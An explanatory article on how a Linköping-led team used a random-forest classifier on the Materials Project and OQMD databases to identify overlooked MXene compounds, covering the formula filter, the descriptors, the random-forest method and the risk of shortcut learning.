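# How Linköping University used machine learning to find overlooked MXenes in materials databases

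## What MXenes are and how some went unrecognised

A MXene (pronounced like the name Maxine) is a solid whose atoms form sheets only a few layers thick, with a metal and usually carbon or nitrogen at their core. Chemists reported the first one in 2011. On 29 October 2026, a team led from Linköping University in Sweden reported in *Science* that it had used machine learning to search materials databases for unrecognised MXenes. Other chemists had made these compounds, often decades earlier, but nobody had recognised them as MXenes. The team found 33 such compounds and then made 11 new ones, according to Linköping University's *Hidden and forgotten 2D materials are discovered with AI* (2026). Johanna Rosén, a professor of materials physics, leads the group, and Ali Saffar Shamshirgar is the article's first author. Colleagues in Estonia and Finland took part.

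Saffar Shamshirgar, Portugal and colleagues (2026) describe the method step by step in *Data-driven discovery and rapid, direct synthesis of MXenes*, a preprint they posted in August. They count 38 overlooked compounds there rather than 33, and the journal version may differ in other details too. Either number is large for this family. More than a decade after the first MXene, Anasori and Naguib counted about 50 MXene compositions in *Two-dimensional MXenes*.

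### From atoms to sheets

The thinnest MXenes have a core of three atomic planes, with carbon or nitrogen (written X) between two planes of metal (written M). The metal atoms in each plane pack together like coins pushed close on a table, and each X atom sits in a hollow between the two metal planes, touching three metal atoms above and three below. The core, which materials scientists call a slab, holds two M atoms for every X atom, so its formula is M2X.

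A bare M2X slab would end in exposed metal atoms, which readily bond to other atoms. In practice, atoms such as chlorine, oxygen, fluorine or sulfur cover both faces and are called terminations, written T. With one termination for every metal atom, the formula becomes M2XT2, and the sheet has five planes in the order T, M, X, M, T. Ti2CCl2, for example, has a titanium carbide core with chlorine on both sides. Real samples can have fewer terminations than the formula implies. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Direct synthesis and chemical vapor deposition of 2D carbide and nitride MXenes* that the usual way of making Ti2CCl2 often leaves only 1.5 to 1.7 chlorine atoms per formula unit, instead of the 2 needed for full coverage.

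Thicker sheets also exist, and the general formula is Mn+1XnTx, where n runs from 1 to 4 and the x in Tx allows for a mixed or incomplete covering. In their 2021 review, *The world of two-dimensional carbides and nitrides (MXenes)*, VahidMohammadi, Rosen and Gogotsi estimate that the number of possible MXenes rises about tenfold if each termination counts as a separate material. The Linköping list counts them separately, so Gd2CF2, Gd2CCl2 and Gd2CBr2, which share a gadolinium carbide core, are three entries. The list includes only the thinnest type, M2XT2, with complete terminations.

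Strong bonds hold each sheet together, but only weak forces act between sheets. The space between sheets is called the van der Waals gap, and its width depends a good deal on the terminations. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues give a gap of 1.44 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) for Ho2CF2, a holmium carbide with fluorine on its surfaces. The gap is 3.22 ångströms for Ho2CBr2, which has larger bromine atoms in place of the fluorine.

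Because the forces across the gap are weak, chemists can push the sheets apart. Wang and colleagues separated the sheets of Ti2CCl2 by inserting lithium ions between them and then shaking the powder in a solvent. The distance from one sheet to the next grew from 8.70 to 12.54 ångströms, and the sheets separated into a stable suspension. A MXene whose sheets have been separated this way is called "delaminated", while one whose sheets are still stacked is a multilayer MXene, or ml-MXene. An ml-MXene film a few millimetres thick may hold several million layers. The Linköping team searched for ml-MXenes, stacked solids that would yield M2XT2 sheets if someone separated them.

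### Etching a MAX phase

The 2011 discovery came out of battery research. According to Anasori and Naguib, researchers were looking for ways to get lithium ions into MAX phases, a large group of layered solids in which slabs of M and X alternate with single layers of a third element, A, often aluminium. They put particles of one MAX phase, Ti3AlC2, into hydrofluoric acid at room temperature. The acid removed the aluminium but left the titanium carbide layers, because the A layer is more reactive and the bonds between M and A are weaker than those between M and X. Oxygen, hydroxyl groups and fluorine from the liquid attached to the exposed titanium atoms as terminations. Molecules such as dimethyl sulfoxide then slipped between the layers and helped separate them into single sheets.

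MXenes are named for how they are made. Removing the A element from a MAX phase leaves MX, and the ending "-ene", as in graphene, indicates that the product is two-dimensional. Chemists have made more than 150 MAX phases, so the same treatment soon produced a family of MXenes.

This process is inconvenient because making the MAX phase usually takes temperatures of 1350 to 1600 °C, and the etching that follows most often uses hydrofluoric acid or other fluoride solutions. In the University of Chicago's *Research unveils new way to make futuristic 2D materials*, the physicist Robert Klie compares the process to carving a book out of a block of wood. Chemists have since found other etchants, including molten salts such as zinc chloride, which remove the A layer and leave a uniform covering of chlorine.

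For years the recipe also shaped the definition of a MXene. In 2021, VahidMohammadi and colleagues, including Rosén, described MXenes as carbides and nitrides "produced by selective etching". Anyone who wanted a new MXene therefore started by looking for a suitable MAX phase. MAX phases containing lanthanides, the metals from lanthanum to lutetium in the periodic table, existed, but Anasori and Naguib noted that nobody had yet managed to etch one into a MXene. A compound that had the right arrangement of atoms but was made directly in a furnace, without a MAX phase, was unlikely to be noticed.

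### Compounds older than their name

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues start from a few compounds already known to have gone unrecognised as MXenes. The best documented is Zr2CCl2, zirconium carbide with chlorine terminations. Shiou-Jyh Hwu, John Corbett and co-workers described it in 1986, together with related compounds of scandium and yttrium. They made it by heating the ingredients in the right proportions at 750 to 1000 °C.

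Corbett and his colleagues approached the compound through the chemistry of chlorides. Zirconium monochloride, ZrCl, is layered, with double planes of metal between planes of chlorine. *Photoelectron and extended-Hueckel study of the double-metal-layered zirconium monochloride* describes the carbon compound as the result of carbon entering a rearranged version of ZrCl. It writes the formula with chlorine before carbon, M2Cl2C, and gives the stacking as Ab(c)aB, where capital letters are chlorine planes, small letters are metal planes, and the bracketed letter in the middle is carbon. This stacking correctly describes the five-plane sheet of a MXene, but the paper classed the compound as a chloride. Hwu's doctoral thesis (1985), *Synthesis and characterization of new reduced scandium chlorides stabilized by interstitial atoms*, had also classed the scandium version as a chloride, with carbon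 as a guest atom that holds the structure together.

Decades later, Dmitri Talapin's group at the University of Chicago came across the 1986 paper, which Talapin calls "forgotten". In a 2023 *Science* paper, Wang and colleagues from the group reported growing Zr2CCl2 without a MAX phase by exposing zirconium foil to methane and zirconium chloride vapour at 975 °C. They also made Ti2CCl2 by heating titanium with graphite and titanium chloride. Other chemists had already made Ti2CCl2 by etching, and the dimensions of the two crystals nearly matched. That result is a good reason to define a MXene by the arrangement of its atoms rather than by how it is made.

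Nb2CS2, a niobium carbide with sulfur terminations, has a similar history. The Linköping preprint traces it to a 1992 paper by H. Boller and K. Hiebl, who made it by a topochemical reaction, which changes a solid's composition while keeping its layered framework. In 2020, Kamysbayev, Filatov and colleagues reported a material with the same formula in *Covalent surface modifications and superconductivity of two-dimensional metal carbide MXenes*. They etched a niobium MAX phase in molten cadmium chloride to make chlorine-covered sheets, then exchanged the chlorine for sulfur in a second molten salt. They were studying how surface atoms change a material's behaviour, and found that the sulfur-covered compound superconducts below about 6.4 kelvin, while sheets with no terminations showed no superconductivity down to 1.8 kelvin. The main text of their article cites 30 works, but not the 1992 paper.

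The history of Ta2CSe2, tantalum carbide with selenium terminations, is less clear. In their preprint, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues date it to a 1993 article by Boller and its rediscovery to 2025. But Loni, Majed and colleagues, who did the later work, wrote in *Two-Dimensional Tantalum Carbo-Selenide for Hydrogen Evolution* (2025) that nobody had made or reported the selenium members of this group. The title of the 1993 article mentions only sulphide carbides, so the early date depends on the preprint's interpretation of the article. If that interpretation is right, Loni and colleagues overlooked a report that was more than thirty years old.

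Their method was very different from the usual etching of a MAX phase. They heated tantalum, tantalum carbide and iron selenide to 1200 °C for four hours, dissolved most of the iron with sulfuric acid, used an electric current to drive lithium between the layers, and separated the sheets in water with ultrasound. They classed the product as a "transition metal carbo-chalcogenide" rather than a MXene, because it combines the carbide core of a MXene with the kind of surface found on compounds such as molybdenum disulfide. The group included Michael Naguib, first author of the 2011 MXene report, and Per Persson of Linköping, who later co-authored the 2026 search. Even specialists who knew MXenes well could reasonably classify such a compound as something else.

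Rosén told the university that researchers sometimes "reinvent the wheel" and only later learn that someone made the same discovery, for example in Germany in the 1970s. Reading more old papers would help, but a keyword search is close to useless for finding them. No paper from 1986 contains the word MXene, and the same compound may be written as Zr2CCl2 or Zr2Cl2C and listed under chlorides or carbides. Databases also record the positions of the atoms, which do not depend on how a compound is named or classified, in a form that a computer can compare.

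### Databases, structure files and classifiers

The team searched two open collections of crystal structures, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD). Each entry gives a crystal's elements, atomic arrangement, and properties such as energy, which researchers have calculated with density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical method for solids. Some structures come from measurements on real samples, while others have only been calculated, perhaps because someone swapped one element for another in a known crystal to see whether the result would be stable. An experimental tag marks an entry that matches a compound someone has made.

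Both databases can supply a structure as a crystallographic information file (CIF), a plain text file that lists a crystal's symmetry, dimensions and atom positions. The simplified lines below describe one of the 11 new compounds, Tm2CF2, a thulium carbide with fluorine terminations. They use the dimensions that Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues measured.

```
_chemical_formula_sum            'Tm2 C F2'
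_symmetry_space_group_name_H-M   'P -3 m 1'
_cell_length_a      3.61
_cell_length_b      3.61
_cell_length_c      6.25
_cell_angle_gamma   120
C     0     0     0
Tm    1/3   2/3   z1
F     1/3   2/3   z2
```

The second line gives the space group, which labels the crystal's full set of symmetries. The next four lines give the size and shape of the unit cell, the small block that repeats in every direction to build the crystal, with lengths in ångströms. Each of the last three lines gives one atom's position as fractions of the cell's edges; z1 and z2 stand for heights that a real file gives as decimal numbers. Only three of the formula's five atoms are listed because the space group's symmetry operations generate the second thulium and the second fluorine. None of the lines identifies a sheet, a termination or a gap, so a program has to work those out from the distances between atoms.

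A supervised classifier is a program that learns to sort things into categories from examples labelled by people. Here the examples were crystal structures, some labelled as ml-MXenes and the rest as something else. Software first turns each structure into a list of numbers, such as its density and the typical distances between its atoms. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal rules until its output matches the labels as often as possible, and researchers test it on labelled structures kept out of the training. For a new structure, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the structure is to be an ml-MXene. The estimate can be no more reliable than the labels, and a high score is not evidence that anyone has made the compound.

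## Choosing which database records to examine

The Materials Project and the OQMD together hold more than a million entries, very few of which resemble MXenes. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues therefore began by filtering the records by chemical formula. They kept compounds of exactly three elements in the ratio 2:1:2, provided those elements were on the team's lists of metals, core elements and terminations. After merging the results from the two databases, they had 541 candidates.

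### The ratio and the element lists

The ratio is that of M2XT2 and applies to the reduced formula, which gives the proportions of the elements in the smallest whole numbers. A unit cell with four titanium, two carbon and four chlorine atoms therefore counts as Ti2CCl2.

Many compounds that look nothing like a MXene have the same proportions. ThCr2Si2, for example, has one thorium atom for every two of chromium and two of silicon, and a large family of metallic compounds shares its crystal pattern. To keep out such compounds, the team allowed only elements that would give compositions "chemically adjacent to known ml-MXene phases":

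| Role | Allowed elements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| M: transition metals | Sc, Y, Ti, Zr, Hf, V, Nb, Ta, Cr, Mo, W, Mn, Co | 13 |
| M: lanthanides | La, Ce, Pr, Nd, Pm, Sm, Eu, Gd, Tb, Dy, Ho, Er, Tm, Yb, Lu | 15 |
| M: actinides | Th, U, Pu | 3 |
| M: other elements | Sb, Bi | 2 |
| X | C, N, O, P, S, B | 6 |
| T | O, S, Se, Te, N, F, Cl, Br, I | 9 |

The M list has 33 elements. It is slightly inconsistent with the preprint's definition of M as a transition metal, lanthanide or actinide, because it includes antimony and bismuth, which are none of these.

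For each metal, six choices of X and nine choices of T make 54 pairs. Nitrogen, oxygen and sulfur are on both lists, so three of those pairs use the same element twice and would give a compound of only two elements. That leaves 51 pairs for each of the 33 metals:

33 × (6 × 9 − 3) = 1,683 possible compositions

If each of the 541 candidates had a different composition, they would cover 32% of these possibilities. The true share is lower if some compositions repeat, as they often do in both databases.

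The figure of 1,683 assumes that X is always the element that occurs once. The preprint allows "any permutation of the three elements", which could mean only that the order of the symbols in the formula does not matter. It could also mean that any of the three elements can be the one that occurs once. Uranyl fluoride, UO2F2, would then pass, because uranium is on the M list, oxygen on the X list and fluorine on the T list, and the numbers are 1, 2 and 2. This broader reading gives 1,584 sets of three elements, each with three possible compositions, or 4,752 compositions in total. The choice of reading has little effect on the final result, because X is the single atom in all 50 compounds that the team listed. A broader search would mainly have added structures that the classifier rejected.

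Gadolinium oxysulfide, which chemists usually write as Gd2O2S, shows how the filter assigns the roles. Sulfur is the only element that occurs once, so it must be X, and it is on the X list. Gadolinium and oxygen both occur twice, so the ratio does not distinguish M from T, but the lists allow gadolinium only as M and do not allow oxygen as M. The preprint therefore writes the formula as Gd2SO2, with M = Gd, X = S and T = O.

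In Gd2O2S, oxygen and sulfur could each be either the core element (X) or the termination (T), so the filter assigns their roles by ratio alone. The element that occurs twice becomes T, which here is oxygen. In a compound with the formula Gd2OS2, it would be sulfur. In Th2N2O, a thorium compound also on the team's final list, nitrogen occurs twice and becomes the termination, with oxygen in the core, although nitrogen is a core element in ordinary MXenes. The formula doesn't show where the atoms are, so the filter treats sulfur as the core of Gd2O2S before anyone has checked that it lies between two planes of gadolinium.

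The lists also widen the usual meaning of "MXene". Linköping University describes basic MXenes as a metal combined with carbon or nitrogen. With only those two elements as X, the listed metals and terminations give 561 compositions. The other 1,122, two-thirds of the compositions in the search, contain oxygen, phosphorus, sulfur or boron as X and fall outside that description. Also limiting the metals to the 13 transition metals in the table would leave only 221. The wider lists let the team find materials related to MXenes that chemists had classified under other names, though it is debatable whether all of them should be called MXenes.

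### Where the databases get their structures

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California launched the Materials Project in 2011. In *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project*, Horton, Huck and colleagues (2025) counted 178,627 materials in the database, covering 228 of the 230 possible space groups. By January 2026 the total had passed 200,000, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). The project took many of its structures from three collections of published crystal data: the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the Pauling File and the Crystallography Open Database.

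The ICSD matters most for finding forgotten compounds. According to FIZ Karlsruhe's *About ICSD*, it covers inorganic structures published since 1913. ICSD staff enter a published structure, and the Materials Project later imports it and calculates its properties, so a compound described in 1958 can reach the Materials Project without anyone rereading the original article. Horton and colleagues report that the project has imported and calculated properties for most of the ICSD's distinct inorganic materials whose atoms occur in whole-number proportions.

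Before calculating properties, the Materials Project "relaxes" each structure by shifting the atoms and adjusting the unit cell until the calculated energy reaches a minimum. The resulting dimensions are usually close to the measured ones, though the project's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a typical overestimate of 1 to 3%. Errors in the distance between layers can be larger, because the project's standard method describes van der Waals forces poorly. For an ml-MXene, this affects the gap between sheets, one of the features that distinguish it from other crystals. Even for a compound made decades ago, the structure file may therefore give a calculated spacing instead of a measured one.

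Other entries in the Materials Project describe predicted structures rather than measured ones. Horton and colleagues report that the project used statistics on known compounds to predict which ions could replace one another, then added the resulting structures. Berkeley Lab says Google DeepMind contributed nearly 400,000 more predicted compounds in 2023. This number is larger than the total the laboratory gives for the main library, so the two figures evidently cover different sets of records.

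The OQMD, which a group at Northwestern University in Illinois began in late 2010, relies even more on prediction. In 2015 it contained 32,559 compounds from the ICSD and 259,511 hypothetical ones. Its developers made the hypothetical compounds by taking common crystal patterns and putting different elements in each position. Most of these followed the Heusler pattern, which has a ratio of 2:1:1 and would fail the Linköping filter. Separate research projects have since expanded the database, some based on particular structures or properties and others on machine learning. *Reflections on one million compounds in the open quantum materials database (OQMD)* reports that it had passed one million compounds by 2022.

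*A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes* (2026) points out that the number of entries in a structural family partly reflects which patterns researchers chose to fill in. If someone took the known structure of Gd2CCl2 and replaced gadolinium with each of the other 14 lanthanides, the database would gain 14 entries that pass the filter, even if chemists had made only one or two of those compounds. The 541 candidates are therefore a poor guide to how many such compounds have been made, and the team later used experimental tags to separate the compounds that had been made from those that were only hypothetical.

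The ICSD, which would seem a more direct place to look, also contains some theoretical structures. *The quest for new materials* (2025) lists its contents as more than 229,000 experimental inorganic structures, more than 46,000 metal-organic ones and more than 30,000 theoretical ones. The Materials Project and the OQMD have the advantage that anyone can search them and download structures for free. Their entries are also easier for a program to compare, because each database calculates its structures by a fairly uniform method and gives every atom a definite position.

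### Merging the two sets of results

Many compounds appear in both databases because both draw on the ICSD. Merging the search results therefore requires deciding when two records describe the same material, and the formula alone is not enough. Gallium nitride, for example, has separate Materials Project entries for its wurtzite and zinc blende crystal forms, which have the same formula but different arrangements of atoms.

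Identical MXene sheets can stack in different patterns. Y2CBr2, one of the compounds on the Linköping list, goes back to a 1995 article whose title names two forms, 1T and 3R. The number is how many sheets the stack contains before the pattern repeats. A search for Y2CBr2 could therefore return two different crystals made of the same kind of sheet.

Conversely, two records can look different but describe the same crystal. One may use the smallest possible unit cell and the other a larger cell that is easier to draw, with different lengths and angles. The space group can also differ. The Materials Project allows fairly large deviations when it tests a structure for symmetry, so it may assign a more symmetrical space group than another program would.

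A computer can get around these differences by reducing both structures to their smallest cells and checking whether the atoms coincide. For the 2015 version of the database, the OQMD's developers treated two ICSD structures as identical if every atom in one lay within 0.2 ångströms of an atom of the same element in the other. They found 32,202 duplicates among 148,279 ICSD entries. A looser limit would catch more duplicates but risk merging crystals that differ.

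The creators of another database, described in *MC3D* (2025), had to do this on a larger scale when they combined the ICSD with two other collections of mostly experimental structures. They began with close to a million entries and kept 72,589 structures after removing duplicates and unsuitable records. They marked 3,305 of these as theoretical but could not rule out that others were too, because the source databases do not always label theoretical structures correctly, and merging can carry such errors from one database to the next.

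Duplicate records could raise the Linköping team's total of 541, but they could not lengthen its final list of overlooked compounds, which has one line per composition. Two records of Gd2CCl2, for example, would still appear as one line. The total also depends on when the team searched, because the Materials Project revises its data in periodic releases and the same search could return a different number after an update.

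### What the filter leaves out

The team searched for a single ratio, which limited the search to one kind of sheet. The ratio matched Zr2CCl2, Nb2CS2 and Ta2CSe2, the examples that had prompted the project, but it excluded the first MXene, which was Ti3C2Tx according to *Fundamentals of MXene synthesis* (2022). Fully covered with chlorine, that material would be Ti3C2Cl2, with a ratio of 3:2:2. The next thickness, M4X3T2, has a ratio of 4:3:2. The search therefore could not have found any thicker MXenes that chemists may have made decades ago and classed as something else.

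The team could have applied the same lists to M4X3T2, which would have added another 1,683 compositions, and to M3X2T2, which would have added 1,584. Assigning elements to the X and T roles would have been harder for M3X2T2 because X and T both occur twice. In a compound containing both oxygen and sulfur, either one could be in the core, and swapping them would give the same composition. M2XT2 avoids this problem because only the core element occurs once.

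Limiting the search to three elements removed another large group. MXenes with two metals in their core have at least four elements once they have terminations, as do carbonitrides, which contain both carbon and nitrogen. Argonne National Laboratory's *From atomic chaos to custom materials* lists features that researchers can adjust, including the choice of metals, the amounts of carbon and nitrogen, the surface groups and atomic defects. Most such changes add an element or alter the proportions, so the resulting material no longer fits the filter.

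Many MXenes in everyday laboratory use would also fail, because the mixed terminations left by hydrofluoric acid, together with titanium and carbon, make at least five elements. Even a sheet covered only with hydroxyl would fail, because hydrogen is on none of the lists. The filter suits compounds made at high temperature with one kind of termination, as Corbett's were. It is sensible for a search of old solid-state chemistry, but it makes the results a poor sample of MXenes in general.

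The test can also exclude MXenes with partly covered surfaces. A sample of Ti2CCl2 with only 1.5 chlorine atoms per formula unit has the whole-number formula Ti4C2Cl3, whose 4:2:3 ratio fails the test. Such a sample may not have been in the databases in that form anyway, because density functional theory requires a definite atom or empty space at each position, whereas the missing atoms in a real crystal may be scattered at random. For the 2015 OQMD, the developers set aside 64,412 ICSD entries because some of their positions were only partly occupied.

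The Materials Project represents some disordered compounds with an ordered approximation, a regular arrangement that stands in for the random one. Horton and colleagues caution that there is more than one way to do this and that the choice can hide important details. A MXene with gaps in its surface might therefore be missing from the database, or be listed with a formula that fails the filter. It might also be listed in an idealised form with complete terminations, which would pass. The core can also have gaps. The 1995 article on the yttrium compound gives its formula as Y2Br2C1-x, meaning that some carbon positions can be empty, but the Linköping list has it as Y2CBr2.

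The element lists also rule out some compounds. Manganese and cobalt are allowed as M, but iron, nickel and copper are not, so a layered iron carbide chloride would be excluded even if it had the right ratio and structure. Selenium and tellurium can be terminations but not core elements. Longer lists would have covered more possibilities but also given the classifier more unrelated structures to sort out.

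No change to the filter could recover a compound that is missing from both databases. Larger collections exist. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026), the NOMAD repository has more than 19.2 million entries on over 4.3 million materials, though these are calculations rather than reports of samples. The greater obstacle to finding forgotten compounds is that some never had a complete structure to enter. Chemists have made thousands of compounds whose atomic arrangements nobody has worked out, often because the only available sample was a powder, which gives less information than a single crystal. If one of them is a MXene, its formula may be in an old journal, but there is no list of atom positions for a program to examine.

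## Training a classifier to recognise the structure

The filter left 541 candidates with suitable formulas but did not check how their atoms were arranged. To do that, the team trained a random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 1,050 labelled crystal structures. Using a cutoff score of 0.8, the team kept 270 of the candidates.

Linköping University describes this work as having "used AI to search materials databases". The AI is a classifier, which is much simpler than a chatbot. It takes in structure files and outputs one number for each, without using the text of any article. The university also mentions supercomputers, but these were more likely used for the quantum-mechanical calculations of the compounds' properties, since an ordinary laptop can train a random forest on 1,050 examples in seconds.

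### From a structure file to a row of numbers

Before the forest can classify a crystal, software has to turn its CIF into a fixed list of numbers, called descriptors. The preprint lists four groups: symmetry information, statistics of the distances between pairs of atoms, density features, and measures of structural heterogeneity.

The thulium compound Tm2CF2 shows what such numbers look like. Its space group, P-3m1, is number 164 in the standard list of 230. Each thulium atom has six thulium neighbours in its own plane, at a distance of 3.61 ångströms. The unit cell has a diamond-shaped base with sides *a* and a height *c*, so its volume is

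V = (√3/2) × a² × c = 0.866 × 3.61² × 6.25 ≈ 70.5 cubic ångströms

The cell holds five atoms, which gives 14.1 cubic ångströms per atom and a density of about 9.1 grams per cubic centimetre.

Some of these quantities depend strongly on the gap between sheets. The team's measurements of two holmium compounds give a volume of 14.5 cubic ångströms per atom for Ho2CF2 and 23.4 for Ho2CBr2, which has the wider gap. Density changes less, from about 8.7 to 7.1 grams per cubic centimetre, because bromine is much heavier than fluorine. Since density depends heavily on a crystal's elements, it is a poor guide on its own to whether the crystal is layered.

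The preprint does not name its software, so the exact formulas behind the descriptors are uncertain. A common choice is matminer, a free toolkit for turning materials data into descriptors. According to matminer's *featurizer summary*, structural heterogeneity is the variance in a structure's bond lengths and atomic volumes, or how widely they spread around their averages. A user's question on a materials science forum, *Is there any other features to describe structures?*, lists density, volume per atom and packing fraction as density features. The packing fraction is the share of the crystal's volume that its atoms would fill if they were solid spheres.

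None of these descriptors directly measures whether a crystal consists of separate sheets. Distance statistics, in particular, leave out direction. In Tm2CF2, a thulium atom's second-nearest thulium neighbours in its own plane are √3 × 3.61 = 6.25 ångströms away. The matching thulium atom in the next sheet is also 6.25 ångströms away, the height of the cell. A list of distances doesn't distinguish the two, although the first runs along a strongly bonded sheet and the second crosses a gap. The forest therefore has to identify layered crystals by combinations of descriptors that tend to go with layering.

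### How a random forest turns descriptors into a score

A decision tree sorts structures using a series of yes-or-no tests on their descriptors, such as whether the volume per atom is above 16 cubic ångströms. A program builds the tree by trying many possible tests on the training examples and keeping the one that best separates the two classes. It then repeats the process on each of the two resulting groups.

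The usual measure of separation is Gini impurity. If a share *p* of the structures in a group are ml-MXenes, the impurity is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The impurity is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture. Suppose a question splits 525 ml-MXenes and 525 other structures into two groups, the first with 420 ml-MXenes and 105 others, and the second with the numbers reversed. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. The question lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, and the program would choose it over any question that lowers the impurity by less than 0.18.

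A tree that keeps splitting will eventually sort every training example correctly, partly by fitting accidents of the data. This is overfitting, and such a tree often does badly on new structures. A random forest reduces overfitting by growing many different trees and averaging their predictions. By default, scikit-learn's widely used free version grows 100 trees, each from its own random sample of the training examples, according to its manual page, *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*. It chooses each split from a random subset of the descriptors, about as many as the square root of the total number.

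The program draws each tree's sample with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. With 1,050 examples, a tree is trained on about 664 different ones, leaving out about 386. The left-out examples provide a built-in check, because the program can test each structure using only the trees trained without it.

A new structure passes down every tree until it reaches a leaf, the end of a branch. The tree's output is the share of ml-MXenes among the training examples in that leaf, and the forest's score is the average over all the trees. By default, scikit-learn grows each tree until its leaves contain a single class, so each tree outputs either 0 or 1. A score of 0.8 means that 80 out of 100 trees classified the structure as an ml-MXene.

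In this invented example, a forest of only five trees classifies two crystals with the same space group, P-3m1. Crystal A consists of sheets with gaps between them. Crystal B has no gaps, and its atoms are bonded in all directions.

| Tree | Conditions for a vote of 1 | Crystal A | Crystal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Space group number from 164 to 194 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Space group number from 164 to 194, and density below 9 g/cm³ | 1 | 1 |
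| 3 | Volume per atom above 16 cubic ångströms | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Space group number from 164 to 194, and shortest distance between atoms below 2.6 ångströms | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | High variance in atomic volumes | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

Crystal A reaches the cutoff of 0.8, while crystal B gets 0.6. B gets even that score because three of the five trees rely on symmetry, which B shares with A. If the third tree had also tested the space group, B would have reached 0.8 despite having no sheets.

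### The 1,050 examples

The training set contained 525 ml-MXene structures as positives and 525 other structures as negatives. The most common space groups among the positives were P6₃/mmc, P-3m1 and R-3m. All three can result from stacking the same kind of M2XT2 sheet in different ways. If every sheet lies directly above the one below in the same orientation, the space group is P-3m1. If each sheet is shifted sideways so that the pattern repeats after three sheets, it can be R-3m. If neighbouring sheets are mirror images, it can be P6₃/mmc.

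Many other materials share these space groups. MAX phases also have the symmetry P6₃/mmc, as do magnesium and titanium metal, which have no sheets. A classifier that had learned only to recognise the three space groups would accept many crystals that are nothing like a MXene.

The main text of the preprint does not give the source of the 525 positives. They are unlikely to all be laboratory samples. The roughly 50 known MXenes and the nine terminations on the Linköping list allow only about 450 combinations, and chemists have made far fewer. Some of the positives may be different stackings of one compound, but most are probably calculated structures.

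Researchers have modelled many MXenes computationally. *MXgap* (2025), a program from researchers in Barcelona that predicts the electronic properties of MXenes, is based on a dataset of 4,356 structures. A collection like that could supply hundreds of positive training examples, though each sheet would need to be part of a stack.

Training on calculated structures helps because the Materials Project and the OQMD also calculate the structures they provide, so the forest would have learned from the same kind of data it had to classify. But calculated structures often come in families that differ by a single element, so 525 of them may provide far less information about what an ml-MXene looks like than 525 independent examples would.

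The choice of negative examples matters as much. The team deliberately chose varied ones, which helps the forest reject the wide range of crystals in a large database. But the formula filter had already removed most unrelated compounds. The harder task was to tell ml-MXenes from other crystals with the same 2:1:2 ratio and similar elements, and a varied set may include few such crystals.

The well-known compound CaAl2Si2 would be a difficult negative example. It has the same proportions as Tm2CF2 and the space group P-3m1, and its atoms occupy the same types of position in the cell. In its CIF, calcium would take the place of carbon in Tm2CF2, and aluminium and silicon would take the places of fluorine and thulium. But calcium ions sit between its layers of aluminium and silicon and hold the crystal together, where an ml-MXene has an empty gap. The forest could distinguish the two crystals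 only by their distances and elements.

A classifier for a related task shows how much difficult negative examples can lower the results. Vahdat, Varoon and Pizzi (2022), in *Machine-learning accelerated identification of exfoliable two-dimensional materials*, trained a random forest to identify crystals that would separate into sheets. Before using it, they tested for layers with a program that treats two atoms as bonded if they are close together relative to their sizes, then checks whether the bonded atoms form sheets, chains, clusters or a continuous solid. All the negative examples in their training data had passed this test, but quantum-mechanical calculations showed that their layers held together too strongly to separate.

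On structures kept out of its training, the forest recognised 513 of 525 separable crystals, or 98%. (The repeat of 525 is a coincidence.) The forest correctly rejected only 49% of the 139 crystals that merely looked separable. If the negatives had been chosen at random, most would have been easy to reject and the rejection rate would surely have been much higher. Any accuracy figure for the Linköping forest would likewise depend on how many of its negatives resembled MXenes.

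### Comparing four models

The team compared the random forest with three other classifiers. A support vector machine treats each structure's descriptors as the coordinates of a point and looks for the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. A multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, passes the descriptors through layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights during training. A graph model, which the team used in a simplified form, represents atoms as points and joins neighbouring atoms with lines, so it can learn from which atoms are next to each other.

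Vahdat and colleagues tried several methods, including deep neural networks, and chose a random forest because it was relatively simple and performed very well. Random forests often work well on small tables of descriptors and need little tuning. A graph model might seem better suited to recognising a sheet, since a sheet is a pattern of neighbours, but graph models usually have many adjustable weights and need a lot of examples, and there were only 1,050.

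The preprint's main text gives no accuracy figures for the four models, though its supplementary material may. Without them, it is hard to know how much better the forest was. Even with them, small differences would mean little. If the team had kept back a fifth of the examples for testing, there would have been 210 test structures, and a measured accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Two models that scored 94% and 96% could easily rank in the opposite order on another 210 structures.

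Picking the best of several models also makes its result look slightly too good, because part of its lead may be due to luck. The usual remedy is to set aside another group of structures and use them only to test the chosen model.

### Symmetry or layers

A classifier can give the right answers for reasons that have little to do with what its makers wanted it to learn. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

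Symmetry is the obvious shortcut for the Linköping forest. If most of the positives belong to three space groups and the varied negatives are spread over many others, the forest could sort most of the training set correctly by symmetry alone. It would then gain little accuracy from the less direct signs of a gap between sheets. Test structures chosen at random from the same 1,050 would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut would work on them too.

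In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) tested five materials datasets for a different shortcut. Research groups tend to specialise, so a material's composition can reveal who made it and when, which may be enough to predict how well it performs. Jablonka trained one model to predict the authors, journal and year of publication from chemical descriptors, then trained a second to predict the material's properties from those predictions alone. The second model identified the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar cells with an accuracy of 0.900, against 0.899 for a model that used the chemical descriptors directly. The predicted publication details did not help predict battery capacity.

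The solar-cell result is less striking than it looks, because a model that always predicted "not in the top tenth" would also be right about 90% of the time. Jablonka acknowledges that the size of the effect depends on the performance measure. The method is still useful, because it compares a model with one that uses only the suspected shortcut.

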